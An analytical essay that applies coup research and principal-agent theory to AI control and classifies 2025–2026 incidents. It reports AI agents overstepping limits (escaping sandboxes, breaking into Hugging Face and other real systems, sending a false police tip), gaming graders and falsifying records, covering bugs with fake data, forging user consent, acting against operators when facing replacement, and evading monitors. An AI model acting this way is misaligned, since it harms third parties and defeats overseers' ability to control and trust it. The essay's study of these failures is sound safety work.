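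The threat of punishment deters small acts of disobedience because the government will still be there afterwards to punish them. A successful coup removes the people who would punish it, so the threat deters an officer only because the coup might fail. Monitoring therefore matters most before a coup begins, while the government can still arrest the plotters.

Harsh punishment can also cause the coup it is meant to prevent. Idi Amin seized power in Uganda in 1971 when President Obote was trying to remove him from his command. An officer has a reason to obey if obeying keeps him safe, but suppose he expects to lose 3 in a coming purge unless he joins a coup. If he would gain 4 from a successful coup and lose 6 from a failed one, the chance of success he needs before joining falls from 60% to (6 − 3)/10, or 30%. Capozza distinguishes between selective terror, which protects a regime, and indiscriminate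 terror, which brings it down.

A second method is to divide the armed forces. In 1999, James Quinlivan described how the rulers of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria had built armed forces parallel to the regular army, and security agencies that watched the army and each other. He called such measures coup-proofing. Erica De Bruin tested one of them, the use of presidential guards, militarised police or other forces outside military command to counter the regular army. She calls this counterbalancing.

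In *Preventing Coups d'état*, De Bruin (2018) used data on security forces in many countries and 16 case studies. She found that coup attempts are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance the military with other security forces. This is mainly because counterbalancing gives some soldiers an incentive to resist the coup, and less because it makes it harder for the different forces to coordinate.

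Counterbalancing has considerable drawbacks. De Bruin did not find that it was associated with fewer coup attempts, according to Hamilton College, where she teaches. In her later book, she argues that rival forces can provoke new attempts because officers resent them, according to Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2021). She also finds that coup attempts seldom lead to civil war, but that the risk rises when there is an armed counterweight to the army, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*. Soldiers in the rival force have both a reason to resist a coup and the weapons to turn it into a longer fight.

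The success rate of coups is a poor measure of safety on its own. Suppose a country has one coup attempt per decade and half of them succeed. The ruler creates a rival force, which cuts the success rate to a quarter but causes so much resentment that attempts double. The country still has one successful coup every twenty years, but it now has three failed attempts in that time instead of one, and each could start a civil war.

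The rival force may also be the one that rebels. *If You'll Be My Bodyguard* (Matthews 2025) finds that coups are more likely to succeed when the plotters capture the leader, and that a counterweight presidential guard makes capture less likely. But this protection depends on the guard staying loyal. In Niger, General Abdourahamane Tiani commanded the presidential guard when he overthrew President Bazoum in July 2023. When other soldiers tried to overthrow Tiani in August 2026, he relied on Russia's Africa Corps to suppress them, according to Al Jazeera Centre for Studies' *Niger Coup*.

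An army strong enough to protect a state is also strong enough to seize it, a problem scholars call the guardianship dilemma. R. Blake McMahon and Branislav Slantchev argue that the dilemma is less severe than it seems because an army that overthrows its government also inherits the government's enemies, and stronger enemies make a coup less attractive. In their model, disloyalty becomes a danger when the government and the army disagree about how serious the threat is, because the government may then overestimate its officers' incentive to stay loyal.

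The basic dilemma applies to AI agents too. A company could keep its coding agent away from every important system, but the agent would then be little use. McMahon and Slantchev's reassurance is harder to apply to AI, because it relies on the army sharing an enemy with the government. An AI agent that escaped its developer's control would not obviously have the same competitors as the developer.

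### Whether the economics of agency covers AI

Hanson thinks ordinary principal-agent theory gives little reason to expect disaster from capable AI. He argues this in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a 2019 post on his blog Overcoming Bias that replies to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano had described a future in which AI systems become very good at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, such as profit or few complaints, and gradually drift away from what people want. Some systems would also seek influence, and people could eventually lose control altogether.

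Economists use the term "agency rent" for the extra reward an agent can earn because the principal can't see everything it knows and does. A mechanic earns one by recommending an unnecessary repair. Hanson expects these losses to grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work. If AI systems do twice as much for people, people may lose twice as much to agency problems, but they will still be better off. He says economists have identified many things that make agents harder to manage, including hidden actions, unpredictable results and easy coordination between agents, but have not found that intelligence is one of them. Most of their models assume perfectly rational agents, and the rents are still modest. He doubts that a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs someone to run the kingdom would be better off with less capable advisers.

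The researchers Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined the same literature and found it much less informative. They searched extensively and consulted specialists in contract theory, but found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Models that assume both sides are perfectly rational can't show what happens when one is far cleverer than the other. Most of the models also assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, so they can't be used to study the risk that an AI system will do something nobody thought of.

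They also asked Christiano whether his scenario required unusually large rents, and he said it did not. AI systems could collect ordinary rents for years and do the damage later, using the influence they had gained. Carlier and Davidson compare this to an employee who uses her wages to buy a gun and shoots her employer. An economist who measured only her rents would have noticed nothing unusual.

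Hanson replied that critics can accuse any economic theory of resting on unproven assumptions, and that those who think AI is radically different have to show why. He added that real employers are often unaware of what their employees could do too, so economists would have had reason to model this if it mattered greatly. He is right that a theory with unrealistic assumptions can still be useful. But he relied on the absence of a finding, which is weak evidence when almost nobody has looked for one. Carlier and Davidson themselves think that new agency models could help estimate how large AI systems' rents would be.

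Stuart Armstrong, another researcher, gave real examples of the child ruler. Edward V of England was twelve when his protector deposed him and became Richard III. Athittayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya in what is now Thailand, lost his throne to his chief administrator after 36 days. These examples can't show that clever advisers are more dangerous than dull ones, since plenty of adult rulers were deposed too. Testing that would require comparing how often child and adult rulers were deposed and how capable their advisers were.

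Armstrong's more important point is that the economic models mostly assume someone will enforce the contract, whereas in a coup the agent overpowers the enforcer. A company director who steals from shareholders can go to prison because the courts and police are independent of the company, but a regent who takes the throne commands the police.

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) gives a standard example of a mine owner who can't see whether a miner is working hard. Hard work raises the chance of a $2,000 find from one third to two thirds, and otherwise the mine yields $500. On a fixed wage, the miner has no reason to work hard, and the owner can expect $1,000. If the owner offers a $100 bonus for a large find, the miner works hard and the owner's expected profit rises to about $1,433. The bonus works because the miner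 can only choose how hard to work. It would not stop him from taking the whole mine if he could do so and nobody could make him give it back.

Hanson's argument is therefore strongest for AI agents that work under effective courts, managers and technical limits, as most do today. It weakens as an agent becomes able to disable those limits.

### Whether AI systems would coordinate

An agent that can't overpower its enforcers alone might do so with others. Kokotajlo, the forecaster who objected to Hanson's calm about AI coups, thinks AI systems would eventually be better than people at coordinating. People are far from perfect at it, so there is room to improve. AI systems might also have methods that people lack, such as inspecting each other's code before making an agreement. They may start with similar values, because many will be copies of one model or trained in similar ways.

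Kokotajlo doesn't think AI systems would need to be allies to take control. European powers fought each other constantly and still divided up much of the world between them. He imagines an island, Atlantis, that hires European workers and buys European technology from 1500 but forbids its own people to learn how the technology works. By 1800, Europeans run the economy and outnumber the islanders a hundred to one. Although the Europeans start as servants and the change is gradual, Kokotajlo thinks the islanders would be foolish to expect to stay in charge.

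Hanson's doubts about an AI coalition come from how people build and use AI systems. Kokotajlo compared people to horses, which never organised against their owners. Hanson answered that horses didn't build humans or bring them into a society of horses where each human served a particular horse. An AI system that starts out serving one company has ties to that company and competes with other companies' systems. Kokotajlo agreed that building the AI systems gives people a huge advantage, but said people would waste it if they failed to make the systems share their aims.

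In Singh's account, officers can act together without a common ideology as long as they expect the others to join, which supports Kokotajlo's claim that rivals can form a coalition. But this expectation is hard to establish in secret, and coups fail because officers who would have joined don't know that their colleagues would have too. Separate AI systems that can't communicate would have the same difficulty, so Hanson is right that a coalition would not form merely because it would benefit its members.

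Copies of one model may have less of this difficulty. An officer has to guess what his colleagues will do, but a copy's own response is good evidence of how other copies will respond to the same information, so they might not need a broadcast to coordinate. In practice, copies work on different tasks with different instructions, and most models include some randomness in their output. A developer would have to measure how much these differences reduce the correlation between copies' responses.

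### Three guards and three copies

Suppose three guards protect a ruler, and each has a 10% chance of defecting. If they decide independently, the chance that all three defect is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. If they are copies whose decisions are perfectly correlated, all three defect whenever one does, so the chance is one in ten. The table also includes a case in which the guards make a shared decision one time in five and decide independently the rest of the time.

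| Three guards, each with a 10% chance of defecting | All three defect | At least one defects |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Shared decision one time in five | 2.1% | 23.7% |
| Perfectly correlated copies | 10% | 10% |

Even the modest correlation in the middle row makes a joint defection about twenty times as likely as with independent guards. A company that uses one copy of a model to check another should therefore not multiply their failure rates to estimate how often both will fail. Buying the second model from another supplier may help, but only to the extent that the two fail on different occasions, and their failures may still coincide if both learned from similar data by similar methods.

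The last column shows that copies are sometimes safer. If one loyal guard can stop a plot, the danger is that all the guards defect together, so the ruler is much safer with independent guards. If one disloyal guard can kill the ruler, copies are safer because they defect together, and so on fewer occasions. A company faces the same choice with its agents. If two other agents must approve an agent's action before it takes effect, the company needs approvers that fail independently. If any one of a thousand agents could leak the customer database, using different kinds of agent adds ways to fail.

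De Bruin finds that counterbalancing lowers the success rate of coups mainly because some soldiers have their own reasons to resist. An agent meant to restrain a copy of itself has no such separate reason. Calling one copy the worker and the other the guard may change how each behaves, but the company would need evidence that it does.

### What developers can do that governments can't

A developer can test a model's loyalty by staging a hundred realistic opportunities to defect and erasing its memory after each one, which a government can't do with a general. A model that would defect at 10% of its opportunities has a 0.9^30, or about 4%, chance of getting through 30 independent staged ones without defecting. The developer would almost certainly find the problem, provided that the model can't tell staged opportunities from real ones. Correlation between copies is an advantage here, because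 what the developer learns about one copy largely applies to all of them.

A developer can also change or replace an agent more thoroughly than a government can replace an officer. When a ruler dismisses a popular general, the general's friends stay in the army and may turn against the ruler. A developer can withdraw every copy of a model it hosts and go back to an earlier version, but it can't withdraw copies running on computers it can't reach.

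Inspecting an AI system also reveals less than it might seem to. Rauba and colleagues argue that systems in which one AI agent delegates work to others have the same two problems as human organisations. The agent knows something about itself or the task that its principal doesn't (hidden information), and the principal can't see what the agent does after taking the job (hidden action). A developer can read every number in a model, but researchers can't yet use most of those numbers to predict what the model will do. An agent may also have produced its explanation for a decision afterwards, and a supervising agent usually sees only the final report, not everything its subordinates read.

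A less obvious risk of retraining is that a model punished for every detected defection may learn to defect only where detection is unlikely, instead of learning not to defect. Either way, it would pass the next round of the same tests. Similarly, a general who has seen colleagues arrested for careless talk may become loyal or merely careful. But a developer can keep some tests out of training and compare the model's results on those with its results on the rest.

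There is also some evidence that the threat of removal affects how AI agents behave, as it did with Amin. Rauba and colleagues cite simulations in which models from several companies acted against their operators' interests after learning that they faced replacement. These results don't show that the models feared anything, but they suggest that developers should test how an agent behaves when it learns it will be replaced, and should not assume that announcing a shutdown is harmless.

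### When the AI obeys the plotters

An AI system could also play a part in a coup without disobeying anyone. A general who commands obedient AI systems could use them against the government. The government would then have lost control of the general, who would still control the AI.

If machines could carry out attacks for plotters, governments would lose a protection they have always had, because plotters now need other people, who may refuse. In Moscow in 1991, the junta had far more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters, according to Orbach. But its members were almost certain that their troops would not obey, and they called off the attack on the parliament at the last moment. With machines to carry out the attack, they would not have depended on the troops' obedience. In the model that Baker and colleagues use, this would lower the share of people who have to join the coup. If that share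 fell to zero, the coup would succeed without anyone else joining the plotters.

A 2025 report that Davidson wrote with two colleagues at the research organisation Forethought identifies three ways AI could help a small group seize power. Leaders could commission AI systems loyal to them personally and not to the law. Insiders at an AI company could build secret loyalties into a model that others rely on. Or a few people could keep the most capable models to themselves and use them to plan, persuade or develop weapons.

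Some of these takeovers would not appear in Powell and Thyne's data. Powell and Thyne exclude cases where a sitting leader seizes extra powers, and they rejected 52 such cases when they built the dataset. They also require the perpetrators to come from within the state, which rules out executives of a private AI company. Anyone who wants to track AI-enabled coups will need a broader definition of a coup.

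Remedies for AI-assisted coups can conflict with those for defection. Training an AI system to obey its operator more reliably makes it less likely to defect, but also more useful to an operator who is planning a coup. Forethought recommends that AI systems refuse to assist in coups, that independent experts check models for secret loyalties, and that no small group have sole access to the strongest systems. An AI system that openly refuses an unlawful order but still lets its operator switch it off has not defected in the sense used here. However, an operator who is plotting a coup can retrain the system until it stops refusing, so its refusal protects a government only if no single person can order the retraining.

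## Sorting the AI incidents of 2025 and 2026

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published long accounts of how their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers. The accounts are detailed enough for readers to consider whether the agents behaved more like a skidding car or a brigade disobeying orders.

### Six questions about an incident

An investigator can classify an incident by answering six questions, preferably from logs and not from the system's own explanation.

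| Question | What to record | What the answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| What had the operator authorised? | Instructions, permissions and limits, including any the operator forgot to state | If the system stayed within them, the instructions were at fault |
| What did the system do? | Its actions and their consequences | Going beyond its authority to finish the task suggests overreach |
| What could it have known? | The evidence it had, at each step, that it was going too far | If it had none, an accident is more likely |
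| Did it conceal anything? | False reports or altered records, and whom they could mislead | Hiding things from the operator suggests defection |
| Did it adapt to correction? | Each attempt to stop or redirect it, and what it did next | Finding new ways to resist suggests defection |
| How did the operator regain control? | Who noticed, how long it took, and what they had to shut down | This measures persistence and doesn't affect the classification |

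To answer the third question, the investigator can run the system again from the same point with clearer evidence and see whether it acts differently. If nobody tried to correct the system, the fifth answer is "not tested" rather than "no". A long incident may need more than one label, because an agent can overreach and later hide it.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model could attack software. It had trained the research model to be highly persistent. Each agent had to exploit a particular weakness in a practice target and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. The agents ran in sandboxes, environments designed to cut them off from the internet and from each other. OpenAI had also turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the most the models could do.

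In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that no model has solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Some may be impossible. Agents that got stuck began looking for ways to cheat. They found that they could leave each other messages on a server that supplied them with software, and then used a previously unknown flaw in that server to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. They took credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories.

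Three outside researchers then spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The researchers concluded that most were trying to learn how the automated grader worked so that they could trick it, whereas OpenAI (2026) had first said that the models were seeking the test's solutions. Within hours of making contact, the agents could generate the correct flags, but they expected the grader to check how they had obtained them as well. The grader did not check this, so they could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

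The intrusion itself was overreach rather than an accident. The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway, while still trying to pass the test that OpenAI had set them.

Concealment is harder to judge. The agents researched ways to falsify the records of what they had done, and about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained some false output. All the cases they saw were small trials. OpenAI found that none of these attempts changed the logs that its graders or monitors relied on, and found little evidence that the agents were trying to mislead human reviewers. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the same investigation describes one of the worst exceptions, in which an agent proposed a malicious software change and gave a misleading description of it.

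Although the grader was not a person, the attempts to deceive it were small, unsuccessful attempts at defection. A company that runs tens of thousands of agents can't read all their records, so it relies on the grader for part of the sensing in its control loop. Similarly, if an officer sends false positions to a computer at headquarters, the government no longer knows where its troops are, even if nobody there has read the reports.

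The agents' response to correction is also ambiguous. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity. Staff traced it to the same test, but the staff on call advised that nobody needed to stop it. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the software server, OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the routes it knew about. Testing resumed on 7 July. By 8 July agents had found another way to leave messages, and by the end of 9 July another way onto the internet.

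This resembles the rebel commander who seizes a fuel depot after the government cuts off his supply. However, the agents of 8 July were new runs. As far as OpenAI's account shows, nobody had ordered them to stop, and they encountered the blocked routes as ordinary obstacles. OpenAI had trained some of them, though, during the weeks when earlier agents were using the server to communicate. It found that training had rewarded such improvised communication, so the repair closed one route without removing the habit of looking for others. An engineer fixing such a model faces much the same problem as a government facing defection. Nobody tested whether an agent would have disobeyed a direct order to stop.

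OpenAI was slow to notice the intrusion but acted quickly once it did. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. On 19 July, OpenAI received an alert about other activity, which it connected to the intrusion a day later. It stopped the tests, removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created, and began rebuilding the affected systems. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model. OpenAI's account of the response mentions no agent that resisted being shut down.

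The intrusion also bears on the dispute between Hanson and Kokotajlo over whether AI systems would form coalitions. The agents formed one within hours, through a channel nobody had given them. While one agent was active, it issued about a tenth of the assignments on the message board. Others ended their own runs early, risking failure, so that the rest could learn how the grader worked. This is good evidence that copies of a model can coordinate with little help, but weaker evidence against Hanson, whose doubts were about AI systems that serve competing owners. Most of these agents were copies of one model with the same problem to solve, and none had a reason to want the others to fail.

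### Anthropic's four cases

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) appeared on 30 July, and a report in September added a fourth incident. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner. As at OpenAI, the models had to retrieve a flag from a fictional target. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but the test machines were mistakenly connected. The instructions also did not specify which systems the models could attack.

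| Model | What happened | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third-party systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has made only a preliminary assessment |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a company with the same name as the fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real, assumed it was part of the exercise and continued |
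| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package that 15 real systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database | Noted early on that this would be wrong on the real internet, then concluded that the internet was simulated |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 systems and broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |

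In July Anthropic considered these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. If that were right, they would be accidents, like a crash by a driver whose instructor has wrongly told him he is on a closed track. In September Anthropic withdrew much of this reading, saying that the models' own statements were not enough to support such strong claims about what they believed.

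Anthropic changed its view partly because of experiments in which it reran the models from points in the original records. When it gave Mythos 5 clearer evidence that the internet was real, the model acknowledged the possible harm more often but continued to attack, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same computer output without the preceding work were much more likely to read it as coming from a real system. The evidence was therefore good enough for the model to interpret correctly, but the model discounted it while trying to finish the task. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, and it calls the willingness to risk harm to finish the task recklessness.

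Opus 4.7, by contrast, went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model's decision to stop was less reassuring than it first appeared, because the model continued its attack in most of the reruns.

Anthropic found no concealment, coordination or goals beyond the assigned task in any of the cases, which rules out a coup. A skid is also a poor comparison, because the models received evidence that they should stop and explained it away, which a car can't do. Overreach fits best, and the experiments show two forms of it. Opus 4.7 was largely mistaken about its authority, so clearer instructions about its limits would probably have prevented most of the harm. Mythos 5 was reckless, and clearer evidence made little difference until no other interpretation was possible. Preventing that kind of failure requires barriers that work even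 when the agent has persuaded itself that they don't apply.

The Mythos 5 case also shows that an agent can get past a monitor without trying to hide anything. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads models' reasoning after a run. It would have missed this incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. An investigator should therefore record both what the agent tried to conceal and what the operator's monitors could have detected.

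Nobody noticed any of the runs in progress, although each lasted 10 to 34 hours, so the models' response to correction is untested. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task, but it had no control for stopping its own run.

Anthropic did not find this January incident until August. Its first search, of about 141,000 test runs, had missed it. A later search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not detected the intrusions themselves. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that people's ability to detect loss of control has fallen behind what AI can do, and the delay from January to August supports this claim.

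The UK AI Security Institute reported a fifth case in August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had given the model internet access on purpose. This makes it harder to blame the faulty connection for all the incidents.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

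In October 2026 Anthropic reported further unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. In one case, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. According to Fortune and The Business Times, the tip was marked as spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

The published facts answer only some of the six questions. The model made a false statement to the police, probably without anyone's authorisation. Anthropic said that in most of the incidents in this set, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The tip was overreach if it was part of an attempt to complete a task, but closer to an accident if the model filled in a form with nothing to indicate that the site was real. The label should stay provisional until someone publishes the instructions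 and the log.

The harm was slight, but Anthropic went two months without knowing that its model had contacted the police, which is a long time. It responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations, a measure that doesn't depend on knowing why the model acted as it did.

### Whether these were losses of control

The Hugging Face intrusion is the strongest case for using the term "loss of control". From 8 to 20 July, OpenAI's agents took actions that OpenAI had not authorised and was not stopping. This meets the Institute for Security and Technology's definition, under which an operator can no longer prevent or constrain undesired outcomes. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, asks what people should expect from much more powerful models if this one could not be contained. An OpenAI employee told Booth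 that related incidents had been happening inside the company for some time.

The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, thinks such language lets the companies off too lightly, and calls their conduct "spectacularly negligent". The agents he describes are programs that prompt a language model for the next step, carry it out, send the model the result and repeat, for days if necessary. Language models produce plausible text, so they can produce plans that are plausible but unacceptable, such as stealing the answers to pass a test. Newport compares the companies to someone who straps a garden trimmer to a dog in the hope that it will tidy the yard. If the dog jumps the fence and damages cars, the owner has been foolish and the dog has not "gone rogue".

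Newport is right about responsibility, but his argument works less well as an alternative to loss of control, because negligence and loss of control often go together. A drunk driver who loses control of the car is also negligent. OpenAI's report contradicts his claim that nobody tried to monitor the agents. Monitoring produced an alert two weeks before the intrusion, and staff let the test continue, which arguably makes the negligence worse.

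Unpredictability doesn't explain the pattern very well either, because the agents' behaviour had causes that engineers can investigate and, to some extent, predict. The 22% of the test's tasks that had never been solved made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. If the behaviour were simply unpredictable, we wouldn't expect it to become more likely as tasks got harder. OpenAI also found that probing of forbidden systems had increased during one of the training runs behind the research model, because it sometimes earned a reward.

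Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who has worked on nuclear plants, told Booth that a sandbox in which agents could download software was never truly sealed. That makes their escape less surprising, but it doesn't explain why so many aimed to use the way out for an attack they had identified as out of bounds.

In ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026), the computer scientist John Thickstun says OpenAI has a financial motive for telling stories about dangerous models, because investors hear them as stories about powerful ones. That is a good reason not to rely on OpenAI's word alone. But Hugging Face had reported the attack before knowing its source, and outside researchers later read more than a thousand of the agents' transcripts.

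OpenAI lost control of its agents, in the ordinary sense that it could not reliably direct them, and then regained it. The International AI Safety Report's definition would probably exclude the incident, because recovery was disruptive but not extremely costly. On Apollo Research's scale it was most likely a deviation, since nobody has estimated the damage at anywhere near $1.4 billion. The same applies to Anthropic's cases, although Anthropic had left the route to the internet open.

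### Counting reports from X

Company reports cover only what companies find and choose to publish. *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed six more incidents in September along with the framework. The Loss of Control Observatory relies instead on what users post on X about their own AI systems. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, runs the Observatory with funding from the UK AI Security Institute.

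Intelligibberish's *698 Times AI Lied, Cheated, and Schemed* (2026) describes the method of the project's first study. The researchers gathered posts that mentioned an AI model and suspicious behaviour and included a screenshot or a link to the conversation. A language model screened the posts, a further stage scored them in detail, and the researchers then removed duplicates. The 183,420 posts from October 2025 to March 2026 yielded 698 distinct incidents. The monthly count rose from 65 to 319.

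The observatory then recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly double the number in June, and more than 1,600 for the year so far, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). Most had caused no significant harm. In some, an AI system had allegedly imitated its user's writing style to give itself permission. Under the six questions, that would suggest defection, because the system would have forged the approval meant to restrain it. But a screenshot is rarely enough to confirm this, since it seldom shows the full instructions or what the system did next.

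News coverage called July a record, but the published figures are hard to reconcile. If July had slightly more than 300 incidents and June about half as many, then June was well below the 319 of the study's final month. Either the observatory changed how it counts, or reports fell during the spring and then recovered, in which case the doubling would be largely a return to an earlier level. No monthly count after July seems to have appeared by early December. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) repeats the July figures but doesn't confirm them, because it is an AI-generated entry based on the same news.

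The larger problem is that nobody knows how much people were using AI agents in those months. If June's 160 reports came from 1 billion tasks and July's 310 came from 2 billion, for example, the rate per task would have fallen slightly even though the number of reports nearly doubled. The 183,420 posts can't be used to estimate usage, because the researchers selected them for signs of misbehaviour.

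People's willingness to post about incidents also varies. InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026) reports that the observatory lists this as an influence on its figures, along with how widely people use AI tools. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July, which may have prompted users to report things they would have ignored in June. Other incidents go uncounted because companies rarely post their failures on X and users can't report a deception they didn't notice.

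The reports still help identify which failures occur outside laboratories. One well-documented case is enough to show that an agent can forge its user's consent, and a developer can then test how often its own agents do so. Unlike the observatory's data, Anthropic's first search included a total number of runs, with intrusions in six of 141,006. That fraction is not a general failure rate, because all six depended on a mistake in one partner's test machines.

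### What the experiments had shown by 2025

Researchers have also tried to produce the relevant behaviour on purpose. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a review from October 2026, examined 19 such studies. It looked for evidence of eight properties that could enable an AI system to seek power, which means gathering resources, preserving itself or resisting interference because doing so helps with almost any goal.

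Three of the reviewers separately rated each study on three points: whether it measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered all of that property, and whether its results would hold outside the experiment. They settled differences by majority vote. If a study failed on any point, they classed its evidence as "speculative". If its ratings were mostly cautionary, they counted it as weak evidence for or against the property.

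| Property | Assessments | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | 6 | Weakly implausible |
| Agency | 3 | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation | 1 | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | 2 | Speculative |

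Situational awareness is a model's ability to recognise and use facts about itself and its circumstances. Reward hacking is earning a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. Goal misgeneralisation is learning a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs later. The two studies of autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself and keeps the copies running, reached opposite conclusions.

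"Weakly plausible" rates the quality of the evidence, not probability. No study scored well on whether its results would hold outside the experiment. In the two studies of self-preservation, for example, researchers invented crises in which a model faced shutdown or retraining, and the models may partly have been playing a role. The review adds that responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous properties realistically, because a realistic test of whether a model can escape would risk letting it escape.

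The conclusions also depend on judgement. Strict scoring makes the verdict on situational awareness "highly implausible", while generous scoring could make it "weakly plausible". The reviewers chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking results, so a fuller sample might have shown less evidence of the risk. But they stopped searching in August 2025 and covered only models available by the middle of that year, so their review provides little evidence about the models that entered other companies' systems in 2026.

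Those incidents have some of the realism that the experiments lacked. The review's main doubt was whether reward hacking would appear without prompting or training designed to produce it. At OpenAI it appeared on a large scale during routine tests, when nobody was trying to provoke it. The review defines strategic deception as creating false beliefs in people or other models. The agents' attempts to fool what they took to be an AI grader would qualify if they were deliberate, as the agents' written reasoning indicates.

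The incidents are more limited evidence about power-seeking itself. The OpenAI agents collected credentials and administrator rights because these were useful for passing a test, which is a small example of the mechanism the theory describes. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic found an agent that sought such access for anything beyond its task, and nobody in these cases tested whether an agent would give up its access when ordered to.

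## Tracing a control failure to its causes before it happens

OpenAI and Anthropic read records after the event to work out how their agents had got loose. Safety engineers in aviation, rail and defence try to trace the causes of control failures in advance, using a drawing of the system. One well-established method comes from Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist at MIT, who set out the theory behind it in her 2012 book *Engineering a Safer World*.

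### Why engineers distrust the single root cause

Older methods look for parts that could break. In a fault tree, an analyst writes the accident at the top and works down to the component failures that could produce it. In failure mode and effects analysis, the analyst takes each component in turn and lists the ways it can fail. Both methods work well for a cracked pipe but badly when every part does what its designers specified and the combination is dangerous. Leveson's example is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which crashed in 1999, probably because its sensors registered the jolt of its legs unfolding as a landing and the software cut the engines while the craft was still in the air.

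Leveson's alternative, the Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), treats safety as a matter of control. A system must stay within limits called safety constraints, such as a minimum distance between two aircraft. People and machines enforce these constraints by acting on the system and watching what happens. An accident occurs when this control is inadequate, even if nothing has broken. Barrett and colleagues point out that, in this sense, safety failures in general are losses of control.

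Safety is a property of the whole system, not of any one part. For example, the same command to delete a table is harmless on a test database but disastrous on a live one.

Oly Sourbut argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2026), an essay on AI risk that borrows the title of Leveson's book, that a disaster has no single root cause. There are always other people and processes that could have prevented the explosion or crash. Leveson found that controls tend to decay, because organisations grow complacent when nothing goes wrong and their picture of the system goes out of date. Weaknesses build up until some event exposes them together. An investigator who deals only with that event leaves the weaknesses in place for the next event to expose.

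Some causes are still more important than others. If removing one cause would prevent a hundred different accidents and removing another would only prevent a repeat of the last accident, an engineer should start with the first.

### The four steps

STAMP's analysis method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), has four steps, which Leveson and John Thomas describe in a 2018 handbook.

The analyst begins by naming losses and hazards. A loss is an outcome that the people concerned find unacceptable. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss if surrounding conditions are unfavourable. A car in the oncoming lane is a hazard, but it leads to a loss only if something is coming the other way. Engineers concentrate on hazards because they can influence the car's position but not the other traffic.

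Next, the analyst draws the control structure, which shows who or what controls whom, by which actions, and what feedback returns. Every controller has a process model, its picture of the thing it controls. A driver who believes a wet road is dry has a faulty process model and may brake in a way that would be right on a dry road.

The analyst then takes each control action and looks for ways it could cause a hazard. There are four kinds of unsafe control action. A driver can fail to brake for an obstacle, brake hard on an icy bend, brake too late, or release the brake too soon. At this stage the analyst doesn't ask why anyone would do these things, or whether a safeguard would help.

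The last step is to find the circumstances that would produce each unsafe action, which the handbook calls loss scenarios. They include cases where the controller acts correctly but the action has no effect, as with the car's steering in the wet bend. The analyst turns the scenarios into design requirements.

### The database that an agent deleted

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, spent nine days building an app with an AI agent from Replit. He described what he wanted in ordinary language and the agent wrote and ran the code, which is called vibe coding. By the eighth day he was complaining that the agent covered up bugs with fake data and reports, according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*.

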